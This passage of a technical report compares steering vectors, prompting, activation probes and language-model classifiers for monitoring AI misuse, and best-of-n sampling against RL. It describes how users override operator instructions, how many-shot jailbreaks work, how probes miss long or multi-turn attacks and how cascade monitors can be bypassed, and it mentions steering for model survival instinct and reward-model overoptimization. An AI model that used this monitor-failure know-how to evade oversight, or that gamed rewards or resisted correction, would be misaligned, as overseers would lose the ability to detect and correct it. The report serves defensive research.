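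The tie with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's published scores and did not run it on their new concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their procedure also keeps the concepts that best match an SAE latent, whereas a developer usually starts with a particular concept and can't replace it with one that steers better.

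The tags were free because forum users had already supplied them, but choosing a strength for each latent took more work. The researchers tried 20 strengths with 20 answers each, or 400 per latent, compared with 140 per concept in AXBENCH. For most forums, the whole experiment took up to 24 hours on an H100 machine. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is at most $60 if the machine has one chip ($1.20 for each of the 50 latents) and $480 if it has eight ($9.60 each). These figures include testing as well as selection, but not training the SAE.

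### Better vectors and larger models

Vectors scored much higher when researchers tuned them for steering. In AXBENCH, a vector trained only to make the example answers more probable scored 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a similar vector but tried 72 combinations of settings and varied the strength during training, and it averaged 0.650. Their new method, RePS, also trains the vector to make answers with the concept more probable than answers without it, and averaged 0.720. Most of the improvement therefore came from training an existing kind of vector more carefully.

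They also tested the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models on 100 concepts, this time with 168 tuning runs per method. Prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, and the best vector scored 1.230 and 1.269, so the larger models did not close the gap. LoRA scored under 1 on both, so a well-trained vector beat this form of fine-tuning there.

One method, HyperSteer, has passed prompting on the public leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain. It is a network that produces a steering vector from a written description of the concept. It has results for only two of the four settings, where it averages 0.917 against 0.903 for prompting, a lead of 0.014 points. Prompting's average over all four settings is 0.894. According to *HyperSteer* (2025), the largest version of the network has almost as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, one of the models it steers. The training compute per concept falls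 as the number of concepts grows, so HyperSteer makes more sense for thousands of concepts than for one.

The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) is much more favourable to activation methods. In the 24 papers it counted that compared them with prompting, activation methods steered better in 75 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks, since AXBENCH mostly tests concrete subject matter. Researchers who propose a steering method also have more reason to tune it than to improve the prompt they compare it with.

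Prompt quality makes a clear difference in SteerScope, a benchmark from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It compares 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, measuring answer quality and side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows some results for the smaller model. Each column gives a change on a scale from 0 to 2, and the last gives the loss of relevance again, but for questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

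| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.197 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.451 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.475 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.585 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 0.562 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.606 |

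Prompts written by a language model strengthened the concept more than a fixed template did, and their loss of relevance was almost two thirds smaller. Anyone who tested a new steering vector only against the template would be comparing it with a prompt that a single call to a language model could improve.

A-PSR, a trained vector that acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, expressed the concept most strongly. It also beats prompting, the previous leader, on AXBENCH's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage, so A-PSR and prompting can both be on the Pareto frontier. A-PSR is a reasonable choice when the concept must be very prominent and less relevant answers are acceptable. ReFT-r1 and difference in means were worse than the written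 prompt in every column.

### When users attack the instruction

An operator's prompt is text, so a user can write more text telling the model to ignore it. Ordinary steering tests do not measure this weakness. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested it with 20 rules for keeping something, such as a telephone number, out of the answer. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it followed the rule, how well it addressed the user's question and how fluent it was, and again combined the scores by harmonic mean.

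When users told the model to disregard the rule, an instruction placed before the question scored 0.427 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.275 on the 27-billion-parameter one. A RePS vector scored 0.870 and 0.734. The instruction did worse on larger models, probably because they also follow the user's instructions better. Placing the instruction after the question lowered its scores to 0.171 and 0.135.

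The vector had no such advantage against many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the only one tested this way, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before the question but only about as well as one placed after it. An instruction placed after the question also tended to leak into the answer, which could reveal the operator's rules.

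Without an attack, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better than the vector did, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 on the 12-billion-parameter model. The extra work of building a vector is therefore easiest to justify when users have a reason to get around the operator's instruction.

### Steering safety-relevant behaviour

Most AXBENCH concepts are subjects such as rental services or academic references. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested seven behaviours closer to the concerns of AI safety: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj computed the steering vectors as differences in means from 204 to 900 pairs of answers per behaviour and applied them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

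For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three capability tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then repeated the measurements on new questions at the same strength. The changes in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions.

Capability was less predictable. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the chosen vectors both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share rose to 72.7 percent with a 3-point limit and 76.8 percent with a 5-point limit.

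Part of the failure at the 1-point limit may be noise. Raj required the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval to stay within the limit, and two of the tests had 1,500 questions each. If steering switches 4 percent of answers between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the interval typically extends about 1 point below the measured change. A harmless vector would then fail a given test about half the time. Showing that a vector lowers accuracy by less than 1 point would take many more questions.

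The vectors worked much better than random directions and directions from shuffled labels, so their effect was specific to the behaviour and not a result of disturbing the model in general. Raj did not compare them with prompts, so an instruction not to flatter the user might reduce sycophancy as much with less effort.

Vectors that passed all three capability tests could still harm skills the tests didn't cover, and their effects on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to freely written answers. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering consistently changes how often jailbreaks succeed, partly because the steering vectors overlap with the direction that produces refusals. An operator who steers for one behaviour therefore needs to repeat the model's safety tests, which adds to the one-time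 work each vector requires.

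## Probes and language-model classifiers for monitoring live traffic

Prompts and steering vectors don't stop every harmful answer, so companies also monitor conversations as they happen. The most direct way is to have a second language model read everything. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a monitor a quarter of the main model's size adds roughly a quarter to the compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent. A monitor as large as the main model could double the compute.

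Long conversations cost even more to monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every new message, the amount it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. For a conversation of 50 messages with 400 tokens each, the monitor would read 510,000 tokens in total, although the conversation contains only 20,000. Storing the processed text avoids much of the repeated work. A monitor that reads only the newest message repeats no work, but it may miss a request that a user has spread over several messages.

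A probe reuses the main model's activations, so a second model doesn't have to process the text. The all-layer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needs about 21,000 times fewer operations per token than an external model with 4 billion parameters.

### What a cascade costs

If the cheap first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per query, the expensive second stage costs c₂, and a fraction p of queries goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

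c = c₁ + p·c₂

Anthropic built a two-stage cascade in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 percent of traffic to it. If the first uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 3, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of that, which matches the share *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

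Making the first stage selective enough to halve p would therefore have cut the total by only 12 percent, whereas a first stage that used almost no compute would have cut it by 77 percent. Anthropic's later system used a linear probe as the first stage and passed 5.5 percent of traffic to the second. The formula then gives a total of about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. This is 7.9 times smaller than 1.3, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Anthropic measured.

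The paper's 40-fold saving is measured against an older classifier that read every exchange. A newer classifier model and faster software account for about a factor of three, the two-stage design for a further factor of 1.8, and the probe for the remaining factor of eight.

### Retraining one layer

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues looked for the detector that used the least compute and could still replace a separate classifier. They trained several kinds of detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The tests included prompts disguised in ways that were absent from the training data, and prompts from red-teamers, people who search for ways around a model's safeguards.

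Their plainest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest language model they tested, which needed 0.6 percent of the main model's compute. A second probe used the same training method but scored each token separately. It kept a moving average of the scores and took the highest value that average reached:

mₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·mₜ₋₁, final score = max mₜ

Here sₜ is the score for token t. This probe performed about as well as a model with 2 percent of the main model's compute, and it required almost no extra arithmetic.

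The best low-compute option was to retrain a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier and reuse the main model's computation from the earlier layers. It performed about as well as a separate model that added 25 percent to the compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear gain over retraining one. Cunningham and colleagues used an illustrative figure of 4.25 percent added compute for the single layer, since Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The main model's weights don't change, so the method shouldn't damage its other abilities.

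Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied another compromise at OpenAI, called prompted probing, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The model first processes an instruction about what to look for, and a probe then reads the resulting activations. This takes some extra compute, but much less than having a model read the full text a second time. Cunningham and colleagues tried a similar probe, at an illustrative 3 percent of the main model's compute, and found that it performed about as well as the moving-average probe.

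These results may be too favourable to the cheap methods. The red-teamers had attacked other models without knowing about the new detectors, so nobody had tried to evade the detectors. The small language models were also a weak baseline. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on amounts of data proportional to their size, whereas a company that planned to run one on all its traffic would train it for longer.

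### Why the plainest probe missed long attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, shows more fully how simple probes fail. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, then tested them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks.

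The simplest probe computes a weighted sum for each token and averages the results over the n tokens in the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

The probe that averaged scores across tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks in long prompts, where a harmful request sat beside large amounts of ordinary code. If each harmful token scores 5 and every other token scores −1, a harmless prompt averages −1. A 1,000-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages −0.4, which is easy to tell apart from −1. With the same 100 harmful tokens, a 900,000-token prompt averages about −0.999, almost the same as a harmless one.

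Taking the highest moving average, as Cunningham and colleagues did, solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance to set off the detector. If one token in 10 million sets it off by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01 percent chance of being flagged, while one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 9 percent. In the Gemini tests, the moving-average probe missed only 1.7 percent of long attacks but flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts.

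The researchers' redesigned probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

The value vⱼ indicates how harmful token j looks, and the learned weight αⱼ sets how much that token counts. This weighting keeps harmless text elsewhere from diluting a harmful passage and reduces the influence of a single odd token. The formula is simplified to show one set of weights, but the probe uses ten.

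The table gives error rates in percent. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that a language model had disguised as stories.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
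| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Redesigned probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
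| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

An attention probe can also handle long prompts if its training data includes them. Including them raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out. The redesigned probe came close to the same accuracy when trained only on short prompts.

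A 22-fold increase in training compute matters more to an operator who trains probes often. Training one small probe takes little compute, so 22 times as much may still be acceptable for a system that screens millions of prompts, but it would seriously hinder a search over many designs. The same researchers had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.64 percent of the probe redesigned by hand.

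The simple linear probe may also have been poorly tuned. On unrelated classification tasks, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of about 0.81, against about 0.95 for the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The paper attributes this gap to training settings that suited probes with 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Better tuning might lower the 6.18 percent figure. It would probably not fix the misses on long prompts, since the more powerful attention probe also had an 88 percent miss rate on long prompts when trained on short ones.

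### Whether a redesigned probe beats a language model

The weighted error combines the error rates eᵢ from nine test sets:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A one-point rise in the percentage of ordinary prompts flagged therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the percentage of attacks missed. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the largest weight because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that flags 1 percent of harmless requests raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

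*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that one version of the redesigned probe outperforms all the language models, but the paper's results table contradicts this. That version has a weighted error of 2.50 percent, which is better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. No probe in the table beats Flash or Pro, though a good one comes close at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost.

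In an appendix, the researchers reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 and chose the probes' thresholds again, which reversed the order. The redesigned probe scored 0.88 percent, ahead of Pro at 0.94 and Flash at 1.32. It achieved this by flagging less, and it missed 39 percent of multi-turn attacks and 70 percent of rewritten ones. The Gemini monitors answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't adjust them to the new weights in the same way.

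The probes had another advantage, because the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average (median 0.3). The procedure is legitimate, because the validation and test data are separate and an operator could do the same. The choice of design mattered much more, with a gap of nearly 4 points between the best design and the averaged linear probe. For the language models, the researchers tried eight alternative prompts and found none clearly better than the original.

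Most of the close comparisons are uncertain because the paper's 95 percent intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The intervals also measure different things, since a probe's shows how much the result would change with another 100 starting points, while a language model's reflects the limited number of test prompts. The 0.6-point gap between the redesigned probe and Flash is therefore weak evidence about which is better. The evidence against the averaged linear probe is much stronger, because that probe did worse than the redesigned one in every simulated repetition.

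Combining the probe with Flash gave the lowest error. In this cascade, the probe decides cases where its score is clearly high or clearly low, and Flash decides the rest. The paper gives the share sent to Flash at the best setting as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. By the cascade formula, the running cost would be about a twelfth of Flash's in the first case and a thirtieth in the second. The intervals are wide here too. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses to screen traffic to Gemini.

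### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's first large monitoring system, from 2025, used one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but increased compute by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

When separate classifiers judged the request and the answer, an attacker could make each look innocent, with the harm clear only when the two were read together. Anthropic therefore built a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

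The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) offsets this overhead with a linear probe. The probe uses activations from every model layer and runs while the model is writing, so the system can act before the answer is complete. Training labels apply to whole exchanges, so if a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same harmless text, ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 50 percent.

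The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

weightₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions k. Positions that already look harmful get most of the weight, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as innocent. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large penalty. Removing the averaging, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers each let more attacks through.

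When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. A high-risk failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

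| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 1,000 queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

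The compute saving is large and well supported. Multiplying the original 23.7 percent overhead by 0.035 gives 0.8 percent, close to the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic quotes. That figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would take a larger share of a smaller model's compute.

Anthropic's final system refused 0.05 percent of live queries, compared with 0.073 percent for the 2025 design that the researchers rebuilt for this comparison. That is a drop of about a third, or 230 fewer refusals per million queries. Anthropic's larger figure, a drop of 87 percent, compares the new rate with the 0.38 percent published for the 2025 system. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system.

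The failure counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. One failure in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, which includes the old design's 0.0187. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, there would be about a 15 percent chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined failures. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models. Experts outside the bounty programme found a way to get past the two-stage cascade on all the questions, so the counts also depend on who is attacking.

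Anthropic cut the compute by more than 95 percent with no sign of lost robustness after an estimated 1,700 hours of attacks, but the data don't establish that the probe made the system safer.

### Deployments later in 2026

The strongest result for a probe used alone comes from the company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of the company's Beam model. The probe was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. They divided long sessions with AI agents into labelled passages. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 found 72.7 percent.

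The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mainly at locating harm within a session. At detecting whether a session contained any harm, the probe caught 94.1 percent of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6 percent, with similar false alarm rates. The comparison also favored the probe, which was trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one attempt at each passage. The same automated system labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe could also learn that system's labelling patterns. A fine-tuned text monitor would have been a fairer comparison.

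Text monitors did better than the probe outside long agent sessions. Alfano and colleagues found that all three of their language models separated harmful from harmless isolated requests more accurately than the probe at low false-alarm rates. The probe also flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged one. At those rates, a million harmless sessions would lead to about 5,600 interruptions with the probe and 300 with Kimi K3, although the text monitors judged each session as a whole and had separate thresholds for this test.

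Reflection AI also found that a probe that needs almost no arithmetic can still slow a system down. With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same four chips as the model reduced output by 4.8 percent. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the software held back each token until its score arrived. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6 percent, but using five chips instead of four lowered output per chip by about 20 percent. The extra chip makes sense only if several copies of the model can share it.

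Much of the remaining cost is engineering. Software that serves a model to many people processes their tokens together, and the position of each person's tokens changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for tracking which activations belong to which request. Operators can worry less about small numerical differences between the computers that train a probe and those that run it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 1,392 such differences for probes that read prompts, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

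*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reuses Claude's computation without a probe. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. The processed conversation is still in memory, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a brief reply. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Anthropic has used it since June 2026.

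This reduces the compute advantage of probes but doesn't remove it, since writing even a few tokens takes far more arithmetic than running a probe. The 78 percent measures agreement with another classifier, not the share of real misuse caught. A user who has manipulated the model into helping may also have impaired its judgement of the conversation, which is a reason to keep a separate monitor as well. Zhang and colleagues treat self-assessment as one layer among several, and report that it exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

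OpenAI runs a longer cascade to look for misbehaviour by its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, another automated investigation and finally people. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the probes inspect every token a model generates.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's estimate, which is much higher than Anthropic's overhead. A cascade can add that much even when its first stage uses almost no compute. If 2 percent of the work goes to investigators that each use ten times the compute of the work they examine, the second stage alone (p·c₂) adds 20 percent. OpenAI's monitoring also has a broader job. Its agents investigate many kinds of unexpected behaviour, while Anthropic's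 classifiers look for a narrow set of dangerous requests.

### Why a probe and a language model work better together

The tests at Google and Anthropic suggest that the activations contained most of the information needed to detect attacks, and that the simplest probe failed because averaging across tokens lost it. A linear probe that scored each token separately found nearly all the long attacks. A few more design changes reduced false alarms, and the resulting probes nearly matched language models that cost thousands of times as much to run.

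Probes and language-model classifiers make different kinds of errors. In the Gemini tests, the redesigned probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash did, but Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested for this difference directly and found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks, and cost less, than adding a second language model.

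A cascade also benefits when the probe and the classifier make different errors. Suppose the classifier alone would wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless traffic, and the probe sends it only 5.5 percent of that traffic. If their errors were independent, the cascade would wrongly flag about 0.055 percent of harmless traffic. The operator could then make the classifier stricter and catch more attacks, with no more false alarms than the original classifier would raise alone. In practice the gain is smaller, because real detectors wrongly flag some of the same harmless requests.

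A cascade's weak point is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. Attackers can search for such attacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* acknowledges that its methods don't greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The operator's main protection is to lower the first threshold until the probe sends nearly all the attacks that red-teamers can produce to the second stage. This is affordable when the probe is almost free. Doubling the share of traffic sent on from 5.5 to 11 percent doubles the cost of Anthropic's system, but the total is still only about a ninth of the cost of running the classifier on all traffic.

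## How good best-of-n sampling is beside reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning both aim to produce better answers, whereas a monitor can only block bad ones. Both methods can use the same reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged model and picks the one with the highest score, while RL fine-tuning changes the model so that its first answer tends to score well.

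### What RL fine-tuning aims for

RL fine-tuning works in rounds of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the weights. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one round can shift the probabilities. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the training tries to maximise

average reward − β·D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model's distribution of answers to a prompt, π is the trained model's, D is the KL divergence between them, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible π multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β):

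π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·D(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other distribution does better.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one scoring 1 and the other 0. With β at 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so π* gives the higher-scoring answer nine times as often as the other (0.9 against 0.1). Halving β raises the ratio to 81. When β is small, the reward model's scores largely determine which answer π* gives, even when those scores are wrong. Real training only approximates π*, because it uses a limited number of samples and every update changes weights that also affect other answers.

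### How best-of-n reweights answers

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. The chance that all n draws rank at or below u is uⁿ, and differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). An ordinary sample has density 1 at every rank, so best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, this factor is 0.5 for a median answer, 2.9 for an answer at the 90th percentile, and 4 for the very best.

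The chance that the reward model prefers the best-of-n answer to one ordinary sample is the average of u under this density:

∫ u·n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1)

The integral runs from 0 to 1. Counting gives the same result, because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to best-of-n.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier:

∫ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

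Both derivations assume that no two answers tie. Researchers often used the second result as the exact KL divergence anyway, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Even a model that always gave the good answer would have a KL divergence of only log 2 (0.69), while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The win rate in this example can't exceed 0.75, because half the comparisons with an ordinary sample end in a tie.

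The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as when it is asked for an essay. It is far off for a question like "What is the capital of France?", even at n = 20. Published charts that rely on the formula may therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves a model and make best-of-n look worse than it is.

| n | Win rate against one ordinary sample | KL divergence, at most | Best win rate any method could reach at that KL |
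|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.98 |

### Close to the best possible trade

The last column of the table comes from formulas for the highest win rate at each level of KL divergence, derived by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Their optimal method multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u). The result is the RL solution with the rank u in place of the reward. Best-of-n's win rate is about one percentage point below the optimum at n = 2, less than half a point below at n = 4, and almost equal to it after that. Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal".

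They also tested this on dialogue prompts with n = 8. Best-of-n reached a high win rate with little change in answer length, while models trained by other methods changed more to reach the same win rate.

The result doesn't account for compute, because KL divergence measures only how far the answers have moved from the original model's. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that comparing best-of-n with a trained model is "not fully fair", since best-of-n draws n answers for each one it returns. They then train a model to imitate best-of-n, and that model needs to generate only one answer per prompt.

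The reward function that selects the answers also determines which ones count as wins. If a reward model scores confident errors above cautious correct answers, best-of-16 can win 94 percent of comparisons with the original model by that score and still give worse answers.

Win rate also ignores how much better one answer is than another. Best-of-n shifts the probabilities just as strongly on a prompt where every answer is about equally good as on one where one answer is excellent and the rest are dangerous. The KL-penalised objective barely changes the probabilities on the first prompt and changes them most on the second. An operator who cares mainly about avoiding a few very bad answers might reasonably prefer the KL-penalised objective, if the reward model's scores reliably distinguish large differences in quality from small ones.

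### The first head-to-head experiments

The argument over the two methods began with experiments at OpenAI on versions of GPT-3. For *WebGPT* (2021), researchers trained models to answer questions by browsing the web and citing sources. They first fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter model on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. People preferred best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 68 percent of the time. When the researchers used the same kind of reward model for RL, people preferred the RL model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 58 percent of the time. Combining RL with best-of-64 did little better than best-of-64 alone.

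Best-of-64 should have won 98 percent of the time according to the reward model's ranking. Some of the gap between 98 and 68 percent must come from disagreement among people, but the gap is also a reason not to read the win rates in the table as predictions of human preference.

The set-up favored best-of-n in several ways. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could score the results afterwards. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the fine-tuned model and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit. RL had more settings to tune than best-of-n, which had only n. Tuning the fine-tuned model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the researchers had originally seen between it and the RL model, so an untuned baseline would have made RL look better.

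Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising too far against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

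As optimisation increased, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the fall overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods, and most of them also vary with the size of the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

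RL moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its KL divergence grows roughly as log n. Each RL update builds on the one before, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may have been unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised. This makes the later optimality result less meaningful in practice, because best-of-n's great strength is its low KL divergence.

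They also compared the methods at equal proxy scores. RL's gold scores started lower than best-of-n's but peaked higher. The researchers mostly used PPO's default settings, so careful tuning doesn't explain its higher peak, though they note that other settings might show different trends. Reaching that peak also requires stopping training at the right moment, which a developer without a gold model has to estimate from a limited number of human judgements.

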